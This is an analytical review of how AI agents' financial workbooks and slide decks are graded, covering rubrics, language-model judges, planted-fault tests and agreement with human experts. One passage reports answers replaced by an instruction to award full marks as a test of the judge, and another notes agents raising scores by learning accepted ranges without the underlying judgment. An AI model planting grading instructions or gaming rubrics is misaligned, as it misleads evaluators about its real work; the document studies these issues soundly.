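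Removing criteria may work better than rewording them. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes CalibratedRubric, a method that drops criteria on which judges disagree. Dropping them raised agreement with human grades on one benchmark. On a financial rubric, this could remove the items that require the most judgment, such as whether a forecast is plausible. The remaining score would be easier to reproduce but cover less of the work.

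### Changing the wording of an answer

An experimenter can also edit the work and keep the judge and rubric fixed. If an edit doesn't affect quality, the grade should stay the same. Deng and colleagues tested this by automatically adding typos, scanning errors, filler words and synonyms to students' answers. Paraphrasing hardly changed the judge's accuracy, typos and filler words lowered it, and synonyms lowered it most.

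Some of the synonyms changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, so the judge may have been right to mark those answers down. An experiment that measured only robustness would first have to check that each edited answer still deserved its original grade.

Empty or manipulative answers fooled the judge less often. Deng and colleagues replaced whole answers with text such as "solution" or an instruction to award full marks, and the judge rejected over 90% of them. In some of the failures, it filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer and credited the student with it. A judge that is given a reference solution when grading workbooks could make the same mistake with an incomplete calculation.

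### Planting faults in clean workbooks

Poeltl and colleagues planted one fault per criterion in copies of clean workbooks, which the task authors had adapted from the reference solutions. Each fault should change the verdict.

The judge graded each workbook three times. Its verdicts were right 98.2% of the time overall and at least 93% of the time in every category of criteria. But it missed 3.4% of the planted faults and 11.1% of the real ones in agents' workbooks. In a workbook with 18 faults, the average in the expert audit, it would miss about 0.6 faults at the first rate and two at the second.

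The test made the faults easier to catch than in normal grading. The judge checked each test workbook on only one criterion instead of the usual hundred or so, so it had only one kind of fault to look for and no other verdicts to track. The task authors also made every violation unambiguous. In real workbooks, some of the "missed" faults may be borderline cases on which another expert would have agreed with the judge.

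The reference solution may also have helped the judge. In normal grading, the judge receives it alongside the agent's workbook. If the judge also received it in the test, it could have found many faults by comparing two nearly identical files. An agent's workbook has its own layout, so the same comparison would show thousands of harmless differences.

Real faults can also be harder to recognize. In one example, an agent built a summary cell that displays "OK" unless one of the workbook's checks shows "FAIL". If a check breaks and shows an error value instead, the summary still displays "OK". The formula looks sensible, and to find the fault a judge would have to work out what it does when a check breaks, which none currently does.

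The mix of faults in the test also differs from that in real workbooks, because the test had one fault for each criterion, while agents break some criteria much more often than others. Suppose a judge misses none of the faults in freeze panes (rows and columns that stay visible while scrolling) but 20% of those that appear only under extreme inputs. The judge would miss 10% of the faults in a test with equal numbers of both kinds, but 16% in real workbooks if 80% of the faults there were of the second kind.

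The test also can't show that the judge applies any single criterion reliably, because it has only one faulty workbook per criterion. Even if the three runs were independent, a judge that missed a certain kind of fault 30% of the time would still catch it in all three runs about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$). A harder test would plant several faults per criterion in workbooks built by agents and have the judge apply the full list. Testers would still know the right verdict on each planted fault, but the judge would have to find the fault under normal conditions.

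### Moving a professional's numbers

Lu and colleagues used altered values to test whether their numerical ranges separate plausible assumptions from implausible ones. Code applies the ranges without a language-model judge, so the same number always gets the same grade.

The experiment took 453 values that professionals had used for six assumptions, including the discount rate, tax rate and long-term growth rate, and moved each one up and down by one, two or three units. A unit is the typical difference between two analysts of the same company, which is 1.47 percentage points for the discount rate. The range was recalculated for each company without that company's data, so that it was never tested on data used to set it.

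The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of values used in the industry. They accepted 80.8% of the real values and rejected 36.8% of those moved by one unit, 66.1% of those moved by two, and 85.4% of those moved by three. Narrower ranges reject more altered values but also more real ones:

| Range of industry values | Real values accepted | Values moved by two units rejected |
|---|---|---|
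| 25th to 75th percentile | 56.3% | 89.6% |
| 20th to 80th percentile | 65.6% | 85.0% |
| 15th to 85th percentile | 72.6% | 77.6% |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 80.8% | 66.1% |

An altered assumption may still be reasonable, unlike a fault planted in a workbook. If the range for the discount rate runs from 7% to 12%, moving an analyst's 11.5% down by two units gives about 8.6%, near the middle of the range. A value moved by one unit differs from the original only as much as a colleague's estimate typically does, so rejecting it is arguably a mistake. The rejection rate for three units is the most informative, because those values are more often implausible.

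The test also covers only the industry range, one of the two ranges that the benchmark combines to grade a discount rate. The actual item's error rates will therefore differ from those in the table.

The results for share prices show why a test needs altered values as well as real ones. A wide range accepted 94.9% of professionals' prices, but it rejected only 38.5% of the prices moved up by two units. It rejected none of the prices moved down, because its lower limit was close to zero.

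## Grading slide decks

Some tasks ask for a slide deck as well as a workbook. In the buyout task, the deck is a memo that carries almost a fifth of the rubric's points. A deck's content can be wrong or incomplete, but a deck can also fail in ways that a workbook can't. Poor design can make good content hard to read, and the recommendation may not follow from the evidence on other slides.

The figures in a deck can also differ from those in the workbook behind it. If an agent lowers the assumed sale price in its workbook after writing the slides, the deck may still show a yearly return of 21% when the workbook gives 17%. Nothing in the deck looks wrong, so a grader has to compare the two files to notice the mismatch.

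### Text, file structure and images

A judge can read a deck as extracted text, as a list of the objects stored in the PowerPoint file, or as an image of each slide.

| What the judge reads | What it misses | A fault that the other two can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text, with speaker notes | Layout, colors, and anything inside a picture | A reminder to "check this figure" left in the speaker notes |
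| File structure: each object's type, position, font, links and animations | What pictures show, and how the text fits once PowerPoint lays it out | A chart pasted as a picture, which nobody can update |
| Images of the slides | Speaker notes, link targets, animations, exact fonts and positions | A paragraph that runs over the chart below it |

A deck's file contains its text, but a list of the objects on each slide can leave out the speaker notes. A paragraph that overruns its text box is hard to find in the file because the file records the size of the box, which may be smaller than the text. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) had to query PowerPoint after it had laid out each slide to measure how much space the text actually took up.

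They then tested how well five language models could recover the file's contents from images of slides. Even for the most accurate model, the predicted and true outlines of an object shared only about 45% of their combined area. No model named the right font more than 42% of the time. Newer language models probably do better, but code can read fonts and positions directly from the file.

Giving a judge a slide deck in several formats at once doesn't necessarily help. *PPTBench* (2025) supplied both layout data and screenshots, and found that language models struggled to combine them. An alternative is to choose the best format for each rubric item.

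### How PPT-Eval scores a deck

*PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, took this approach. The benchmark has 120 tasks, such as sorting a table or replacing a diagram with a flowchart, based on 12 existing PowerPoint files. Each task has its own rubric, arranged as a tree whose branches end in individual checks scored from 0 to 1. Some checks use only code, while others use a language model to assess the text or images.

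The scores then combine upward through the tree. Critical checks cover what the task asked for. Non-critical ones cover matters such as style and unrequested changes. Where a branch has both kinds, its score is

$$s = \max\bigl\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{non}})\bigr\},$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{non}}$ are the average scores of the critical and non-critical checks. If a branch has only one kind, its score is the plain average.

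One task was to add a text box explaining the word "prostomium" above that word on a diagram of an earthworm. An attempt with the right text in the wrong place scored 0.67. If it had also failed half of the non-critical checks, its score under the formula would have been about 0.52. On any branch where formatting is non-critical, ugly formatting alone can lower the score by at most 0.3, so the score mostly reflects whether the edit was made.

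Language models drafted the rubrics, and six experts corrected more than 81% of them. Some corrections changed the method of checking. One draft used code to decide whether a background was light blue, which proved fragile, so the experts had a language model look at the slide instead. To check a link to slide 34, they wrote code that reads the link's target from the file. Writing and correcting the rubrics took about 150 hours of human work.

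To check the scores against human judgment, the annotators made two to four edited files for each of 30 tasks, aiming for different levels of completion.

| Intended level | Expected score | Files that scored in the expected range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0 but below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | At least 0.5 but below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect | 1 | 89% |

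Kendall's tau-b between the scores and the intended levels was 0.77, but this was raised by the inclusion of untouched files and perfect edits, which are easy to tell apart. For partly finished work, only around half of the scores fell in the expected range. The people who made the files also set the intended levels, so the correlation isn't comparable with agreement between independent graders. Gandhi and colleagues later fixed the faults they found in these rubrics, so the final versions may be somewhat better.

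One disagreement between the annotator and the judge involved both a difference of taste and a mistake. The task was to add suitable emojis beside the types of social class on a slide. The annotator considered the result perfect, but the judge scored it 0.5 using the rubric. The judge criticized the placement and objected to a king beside "classless society", but that emoji was a farmer. A better judge would recognize the farmer but might still criticize the placement.

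About half of the tasks (61) have checks whose results can vary between runs. Gandhi and colleagues graded two agents' files for these tasks five times each. The standard deviation of the scores was typically about 0.03 for one agent and 0.08 for the other. When they replaced the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-4.1, scores changed by 0.1 on average. They don't report agreement on content and design separately.

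### Agreement on content and on design

*PPTAgent* (Zheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest separate figures. Its scoring method, PPTEval, is unrelated to PPT-Eval. Four graduate students scored 250 decks, of which 50 were real presentations and 200 came from slide-generating software. They rated three qualities from 1 to 5, and a judge based on GPT-4o scored the same decks on the same scale. The paper reports agreement among the students as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

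| Quality | Agreement among people (kappa) | Judge with people (Pearson correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Design | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Coherence across the deck | 0.54 | 0.55 |

People agreed with each other equally well on content and design, but the judge agreed with them more on design. One likely reason is that some of the software produced decks with almost no design, and such wide differences between decks raise the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores.

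"Content" also has a narrow meaning here. The criteria require concise, grammatical text with relevant images. The graders didn't compare the slides with a source, so a deck with the wrong revenue figure could still get 5 out of 5.

A smaller study suggests that judges can be much worse at assessing design. In *Seeing Like a Designer Without One* (2025), language models rated six decks from 0 to 10. Scores from a specialized visual method correlated with the audience's ratings at least 1.79 times as strongly as the language models' scores did. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the models' correlation was at most 0.56. Six decks are too few for a firm conclusion.

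*PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks decks against their sources. Each of its 238 tasks has about 54 yes/no items, plus one per slide on whether the source supports everything on that slide. The items fall into five equally weighted groups: basics (such as logical flow), visual design, completeness, correctness, and faithfulness to the source.

On 24 of the tasks, people ranked decks from five systems by overall quality. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks) of 0.53 with the checklist's and 0.66 with each other. The correlation between people's rankings and the checklist's was 0.63 using only the basics and visual design, and 0.32 using only the three source-based groups. (The published table swaps the labels for these last two results, judging by its tick marks and the accompanying discussion.) With so few tasks, each average has a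 standard error of roughly 0.1.

Chen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Participants typically spent about three minutes ranking the five decks, and the source material averages 34 pages per task, so they could hardly have checked the facts. The 0.32 is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge reads sources correctly. Testing that would require giving experts enough time to verify each item.

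Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found more support for source checks in *UniPPTBench*, which compared automatic and human rankings of up to nine slide-generating systems. Every deck was scored on five general qualities, such as engagement and visual consistency. Decks based on source material were also scored on how they used it, such as whether the charts support the claims beside them. In the table below, the last column gives the published Spearman correlations between automatic and human rankings, and the third column is derived from the published averages.

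| Source material | Systems | General scores only | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just a short request | 8 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| One long document | 9 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Document with charts and images | 9 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Several documents | 7 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Source checks brought the ranking much closer to people's in two of the three settings where they applied. But with so few systems, a single one can change the correlation a lot. On documents with charts, AutoSlides ranked eighth on the general scores, while people ranked it third. Including the source scores moved it up to third, which accounts for most of the improvement in that setting.

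### The argument across slides

In Zheng and colleagues' study, people agreed least about coherence, both with one another and with the judge. Kang and colleagues found a related weakness when they shuffled the slides of a deck and asked language models to restore the order. Kendall's tau with the true order was between 0.04 and 0.12, hardly better than guessing. In *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), two judges compared deck-restyling methods on seven qualities and disagreed about the best method only for coherence across the deck.

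In *SlideLab*, Vats, Sharma and Wang (2026) tried to improve on this with ConfArena, a simulated conference talk. Three language-model attendees go through the slides in order and ask questions when something is unclear, while an examiner compares the deck with the research paper it presents. Going through the slides in order made little difference to the scores for most qualities. ConfArena's scores and those of an examiner that graded each slide separately correlated at 0.98 for design and 0.94 for unsupported claims, but at only 0.55 for problems with the flow of the talk.

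Vats and colleagues also planted faults in 15 decks, including shuffled slides, missing slides and a false number. Shuffling the slides added about seven flow problems per deck to ConfArena's count, and the false number mainly raised the count of unsupported claims. PresentBench's relevant scores for the same decks did not reflect the false number or the missing slides.

Its scoring formula may explain why it missed the number. One false number makes one slide fail the faithfulness check, which lowers the score of a 19-slide deck by about 1 point out of 100. If the slide already contained another unsupported claim, the false number doesn't lower the score on that check any further. A firm would probably consider a false purchase price much more serious than that, so a deck rubric needs a heavily weighted item or a gate for key figures.

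ConfArena's agreement with people is harder to interpret. For 30 papers, annotators chose the best of four decks from different systems. ConfArena picked the majority's choice 78% of the time and an individual annotator's choice 70.5% of the time. But SlideLab, the authors' own system, was the majority's choice for 23 of the 30 papers and received 96 of the 120 individual votes. A rule that always picked SlideLab's deck would have matched 77% of majorities and 80% of individual votes, so these figures don't show that ConfArena can tell which deck is best for a particular paper.

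### Checkable items and matters of taste

Some rubric items for a deck have a definite answer, such as whether it includes a section on risks or whether the purchase price matches the workbook. Checking a figure against the workbook still takes some care. If an agent built the workbook from scratch, the buyer's return could be in any cell, so a judge has to find it before code can compare the numbers. The rubric also has to allow for rounding, since 17% on a slide is a fair way to report 17.4%.

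Other items depend on the audience or on taste, such as whether the slides are visually appealing. *X+Slides* (2026) points out that most benchmarks treat the importance of each fact as fixed, although it depends on who will see the deck. A buyer's investment committee looks for the return, while a lender cares more about whether the company can repay its loans in a bad year. Rubric writers can make such items less subjective by naming the audience and limiting things like the number of bullet points per slide, as Chen and colleagues do, but a deck can meet every limit and still look dull.

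Graders of slide decks probably agree less about taste than about facts, as they do for workbooks, but the evidence on decks doesn't establish this. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people agreed as well on design as on content, but both required judgment, so the comparison doesn't test whether graders agree more about facts.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for judges. When they damaged slides to varying degrees, pairs of judges often correlated above 0.8 on damage to layout and style, and at most about 0.55 on damage to text. But obvious layout damage is much easier to agree on than whether a competent design suits its audience.

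No study appears to have measured how well graders agree on whether a deck matches its workbook. The published agreement figures for the buyout rubric and BankerToolBench combine decks with other work. To measure this, two experts would have to grade the same decks independently with the workbooks open, and report their agreement on factual items separately from their agreement on matters of taste.

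## Whether consistent scores track professional quality

Two graders can agree on every rubric item for a workbook or slide deck and still reward the wrong things. If a rubric gave ten points for a blue title, graders would almost always agree on whether to award them. Researchers have to compare scores with something outside the rubric to find out whether they track quality, such as the skill of the person who did the work or whether a firm could use the file.

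### People of known skill

Lu and colleagues recruited 55 people and had each complete three tasks from their GAUGE benchmark. The participants received the same historical accounts as the agents, produced the same three files (a workbook, a short memo and a list of assumptions) and had no internet access. The same code and judge scored their work. But agents had to finish within 30 minutes, while the typical participant took over three hours.

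| Group | Tasks completed | Mechanical items passed | Judgment items passed | Finished files failing a gate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 100% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% | 88.3 |
| 18 junior analysts | 94% | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% | 66.0 |
| 25 finance students | 81% | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% | 43.2 |
| Best agent (Claude Fable 5) | 100% | 93% | 78% | 10% | 53.4 |

Unfinished tasks count as zero in the score. The groups hardly overlap, and the lowest senior score (83.8) is above the highest junior score (76.6). Adjusting for which tasks each person received changes the gaps by less than two points.

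Senior analysts passed 30 percentage points more of the items that need financial judgment than junior analysts did, but only 7 points more of the mechanical items, such as whether cash matches across the statements. This is good evidence that the score rises with experience. The larger gap on judgment items is what one would expect if those items measure something analysts learn on the job.

Still, groups this far apart are an easy test, since the share of tasks completed puts them in the same order without any rubric. The study doesn't show that the score can separate two seniors, or two agents a few points apart. Showing that would require independent ratings of individual workbooks. The score may also work less well for agents than for people. A student who lists specific, measurable risks has probably thought about the company, but a language model can write such a list without building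 any of the risks into its forecast.

The comparison between people and agents is harder to trust. Fable 5's total is 12.6 points lower than the juniors', even though it did better than they did in every other column of the table. Extra credit for excellent work could explain some of this, but the seniors scored 88.3, well above the maximum of about 79 that the published formula seems to allow.

The juniors' figure has the same problem. Their finished workbooks averaged 69.9, but 55% of them failed a gate, which caps the score at 60 or less. The rest would have to average at least 82 to produce that overall average.

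Either the published formula is incomplete or the human and agent scores are on different scales. Different scales would explain why each human group's score for finished work is close to its pass rates on the items, while Fable 5's score is far below its pass rates. By pass rates alone, Fable 5 would rank between the juniors and the seniors, so the reported finding that 15 of the 18 juniors outscored the best agent is doubtful. The order of the three human groups is more reliable, because it is the same in every column of the table.

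### Scores and files that need rebuilding

A firm mostly wants to know whether it can use a file. Krumdick and colleagues used the graders' reviews to decide whether each of the 30 files in their human-graded sample would be more efficient to redo than to revise. This was true of one of the ten files by professionals, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude Opus 4.6's. Both agents date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

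| Task | Type | Professional | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Splunk | Merger | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | Merger | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Merck | Three-statement | **67.6** | 73.8 | **36.5** |
| Rackspace | Three-statement | 77.4 | **49.2** | **67.6** |
| Electronic Arts | Buyout | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Walgreens | Buyout | 74.4 | **61.6** | **35.3** |
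| Carnival | Lender | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MGM | Lender | 76.0 | 71.6 | **62.5** |
| AutoZone | Discounted cash flow | 88.6 | 78.7 | **58.7** |
| Thor | Discounted cash flow | 85.0 | 70.5 | **61.1** |
| Average | | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
| Files that needed rebuilding | | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The bold figures are the nine lowest scores. They split one, two and six between the columns, as do the graders' rejections. The counts are therefore consistent with a single cutoff between 67.6% and 69.9%, but they don't prove that the graders rejected these nine files.

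If the cutoff is real, it supports the rubric's principle of deducting points according to the effort a repair would take. It also means an average is a poor measure of how many files are usable. GPT-5.4's AutoZone workbook scored 10 points below the professional's, but both would be worth revising. GPT-5.4's Cisco workbook and Opus 4.6's Rackspace workbook are 2.3 points apart, but they would fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Opus 4.6's average of 61.8% combines four files that scored above 70% with two that scored about 36%.

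The verdicts and scores come from the same graders' reviews, so a grader with a poor impression of a file could have marked it down on both. The professionals' files also had a different grader. With only ten files per column, counts of one and two differ by a single workbook, and even a split of one and six would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the files were equally good.

A grader can judge a file worth revising without estimating how long the revision would take. The agents took an hour or less on average, compared with more than 18 hours for the professionals, so a flawed file could still save a lot of time if an analyst could fix it in an afternoon.

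The 69% cutoff applies only to scores from people. The language-model judge in the same study scored much more generously, so a firm that applied the cutoff to the judge's scores would probably accept many files that human graders would want rebuilt.

### High averages and few passes

Poeltl and colleagues tested newer agents in October 2026 and found a wide gap between average scores and pass rates. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, averaged up to 90.1 out of 100. But the highest pass rate among more than 20 agents was only 16% of the 101 tasks, achieved by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, and many of the weaker agents passed none. The tasks and rubric differ from those of *FrontierFinance*, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show whether agents improved during the year.

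Wrong answers explain only part of the low pass rate. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and the top agents solved most of the easy tasks. Since no agent passed more than 16% of tasks, on over 40% of tasks the most accurate one must have produced a workbook with every answer correct and still failed on other criteria.

It is less clear whether a professional would reject those workbooks. Some faults are serious, such as a timeline that users can extend only by editing it manually. But pass rates varied a lot between products built on the same language model, while numerical accuracy stayed about the same. The pass rate therefore partly measures how a product lays out and documents its work, which matters more to some users than to others.

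A comparison with people would help, but Poeltl and colleagues decided against one. They argue that a quality standard should follow from what the work requires, and that a human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, their time and whether anyone reviewed their work. This is a reasonable way to set a standard, but it makes the 16% hard to interpret. Agents would be far behind if experienced modelers passed 90% of the tasks, but if they passed only 30%, the rule would probably be rejecting a lot of acceptable work. The reference solutions can't replace a human comparison, because the team used them to show that each criterion can be met on its own, and modified them where necessary.

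When agents got answers wrong, the workbook often looked sound. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44% of these failures to misread instructions and 28% to a lack of professional judgment, such as repaying debt only from cash while a credit line remained unused. On one task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for the cash movement, which was 26.4 million. The two causes account for 85% of failures by the Claude and GPT agents but 52% of those by the other agents, which more often made errors in building or delivering the file. As agents improve, criteria about structure and formatting will probably catch fewer of the remaining failures.

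### Whose answer is the standard

Code that compares a workbook with an answer key gives the same result every time, but the key may not be a fair standard. When Lu and colleagues used professional analysts' workbooks as keys for one another, the median workbook matched its key on only a third of the quantities (a score of 0.33). The test covered 137 workbooks for 65 companies, with two or three per company. To count as a match, a revenue forecast had to be within 5% of the key, the discount rate within half a percentage point and the share price within 10%.

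Of the 108 comparisons that covered at least three quantities, 100 would fail with a pass mark of 0.70. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched on each quantity.

| Quantity | Comparisons | Standard tolerance | Three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 82 | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 43 | 47% | 60% |
| Extra return that investors expect from shares | 86 | 42% | 81% |
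| Tax rate | 100 | 32% | 66% |
| Beta (how strongly the share moves with the market) | 96 | 27% | 67% |
| Long-term growth rate | 30 | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | 34 | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate | 122 | 13% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less on quantities that depend more on judgment. The discount rate fits this pattern because analysts calculate it from several other rows of the table, so differences in those rows can accumulate. But the percentages also depend on how strict each tolerance is. Two analysts' discount rates typically differ by 1.47 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.5 was bound to produce few matches.

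Timing doesn't explain the low scores, although analysts who worked at different times would use different figures. Among the 42 comparisons based on the same fiscal year's data, the median was still 0.33. None of the 14 that included a share price matched within 10%.

The audit can't show which analyst was right, and some of the disagreement may come from mistakes. It is also evidence only against answer keys, not against rubrics that have graders check whether an assumption has a documented reason.

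Criteria written by a single expert can raise a similar problem. Lee and colleagues tested how much the choice of rubric matters by keeping the answers and judges fixed. They used 125 questions from three finance benchmarks with public expert rubrics, and answers from eight language models. Three judges graded the answers by majority vote, first with the expert rubrics and then with rubrics from FinAutoRubric and other automatic generators, which had not seen the answers.

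FinAutoRubric's rubrics tracked the experts' scoring about as closely as the best competing generator's rubrics did, but FinAutoRubric's included the value the expert was checking for on more of the criteria. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two rubrics check the same things.

The comparison treats the expert rubric as correct, which is debatable when experts disagree as much as the analysts did. Lee and colleagues also found that FinAutoRubric's scores agreed with human grading, and that in-house analysts preferred its rubrics in a blind review. Those analysts may share the developers' idea of a good rubric, so the same preference among reviewers from other firms would be more convincing.

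Public rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Samaya Research's *System Performance* compares AI systems on 220 financial research questions by the share of expert-written criteria that their answers satisfy. Another group of experts could write equally defensible criteria that favor a different system.

### Grading against ranges from practice

Because analysts disagree, Lu and colleagues grade some figures against ranges from professional practice. These ranges are much fairer to professionals than a single answer key. They contained 82% of analysts' discount rates, while only 13% of the rates matched another analyst's within the standard tolerance.

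One of the range-based items, on the company's value relative to its earnings, still depends heavily on a single analyst. A response earns full marks only if its ratios are within 20% of those in one professional's workbook, and partial credit if they are within 40%. But two analysts' estimates of the same company's share price typically differ by 25%. If their earnings forecasts were similar, more than half of analysts would miss the range for full marks on the price-to-earnings ratio.

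The range rule also gives a guessed discount rate of 9% the same points as a carefully derived 9%, although other items in GAUGE do grade the reasoning. About 40% of the agents' discount rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in professional workbooks, which suggests that agents often picked a round figure.

Agents can raise their scores by learning what the ranges are. Lu and colleagues gave an agent tables of typical assumptions for each industry, with no figures from the company it had to value. Its valuation score rose by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 6.7), while its mechanical score did not change.

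They also trained a language model on 146 earlier attempts at similar tasks. The model's valuation score rose by 8.4 points, but its assumptions score fell by 4.9 and its overall score hardly changed. In both experiments, most of the gain came from items graded by ranges. Lu and colleagues interpret this as learning which numbers professionals use without learning the judgment behind them.

Common practice can be wrong. If most analysts of an industry overestimate its growth, a rubric's accepted range based on their forecasts will include the overestimate and may exclude the correct figure. Graders applying that range would all deduct points from an analyst who had a good reason for an unusual forecast.

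### Totals that hide failure

A total score can mislead even when every rubric item is sound. In MBABench-2.0, an untouched input workbook would generally earn about 50 of 100 points because it already meets many of the structure and formatting criteria. Poeltl and colleagues warn that this can make scores look deceptively high.

An untouched workbook scores 50, so readers can compare agents better by measuring from 50 instead of zero. An agent that scores 90 is 80% of the way from an untouched workbook to a perfect one, and an agent that scores 70 is 40% of the way. The first agent has therefore done about twice as much of what the rubric rewards, though its raw score is only 20 points higher.

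Gates can catch a fatal fault that a total score hides. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a workbook valuing Verizon passed 96% of its rubric items even though its balance sheet didn't balance. Its sheet of checks displayed "FAIL" for each of the five forecast years, with a gap that grew from $83 billion to $96 billion. The memo valued the shares at about $35 to $42, while the workbook gave $108.57. Without the gate, GAUGE's formula would have given the workbook 69.6 points, well above the best agent's average of 53.4.

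Such cases had little effect on the ranking of agents, since rescoring without gates changed the order of only 11 of the 276 pairs. The rescoring also gave every item equal weight and lowered the credit for a pass from 60 points to 50, so some of the 11 changes may have other causes than the gates.

In 10 of the 11 pairs, the agent that had failed gates more often ranked higher under the version without gates. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that plain sums reward broken workbooks, but removing a penalty will help the agents that incurred it most, so the result mainly confirms that the gates lower scores as intended. Experts would have to compare the workbooks in those pairs to show that the ranking with gates is better.

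Professionals' own files give the gates mixed support. More experienced participants failed the gates less often, as they should. But Lu and colleagues originally required 12 research workbooks from brokers to pass every gate, and the workbooks did not meet this requirement. They contained broken links to data terminals, combined several statements on one sheet and had typed-in assumptions where the gates required formulas. Lu and colleagues kept the caps and instead tested the gates on workbooks in the required format.

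That is defensible when the task specifies the format, but it means a failed gate doesn't always indicate a bad financial model. It also helps explain why the best agent failed gates less often than the senior analysts, since people who build a workbook by hand tend to deviate from a prescribed layout that software can follow exactly.

One gate was too broad at first. It required every number in the memo to appear in the agent's list of assumptions. The code applied this rule with perfect consistency, but 77% of the agents' submissions failed it because memos also contain rounded and derived figures. Lu and colleagues then narrowed the rule and rescored everything.
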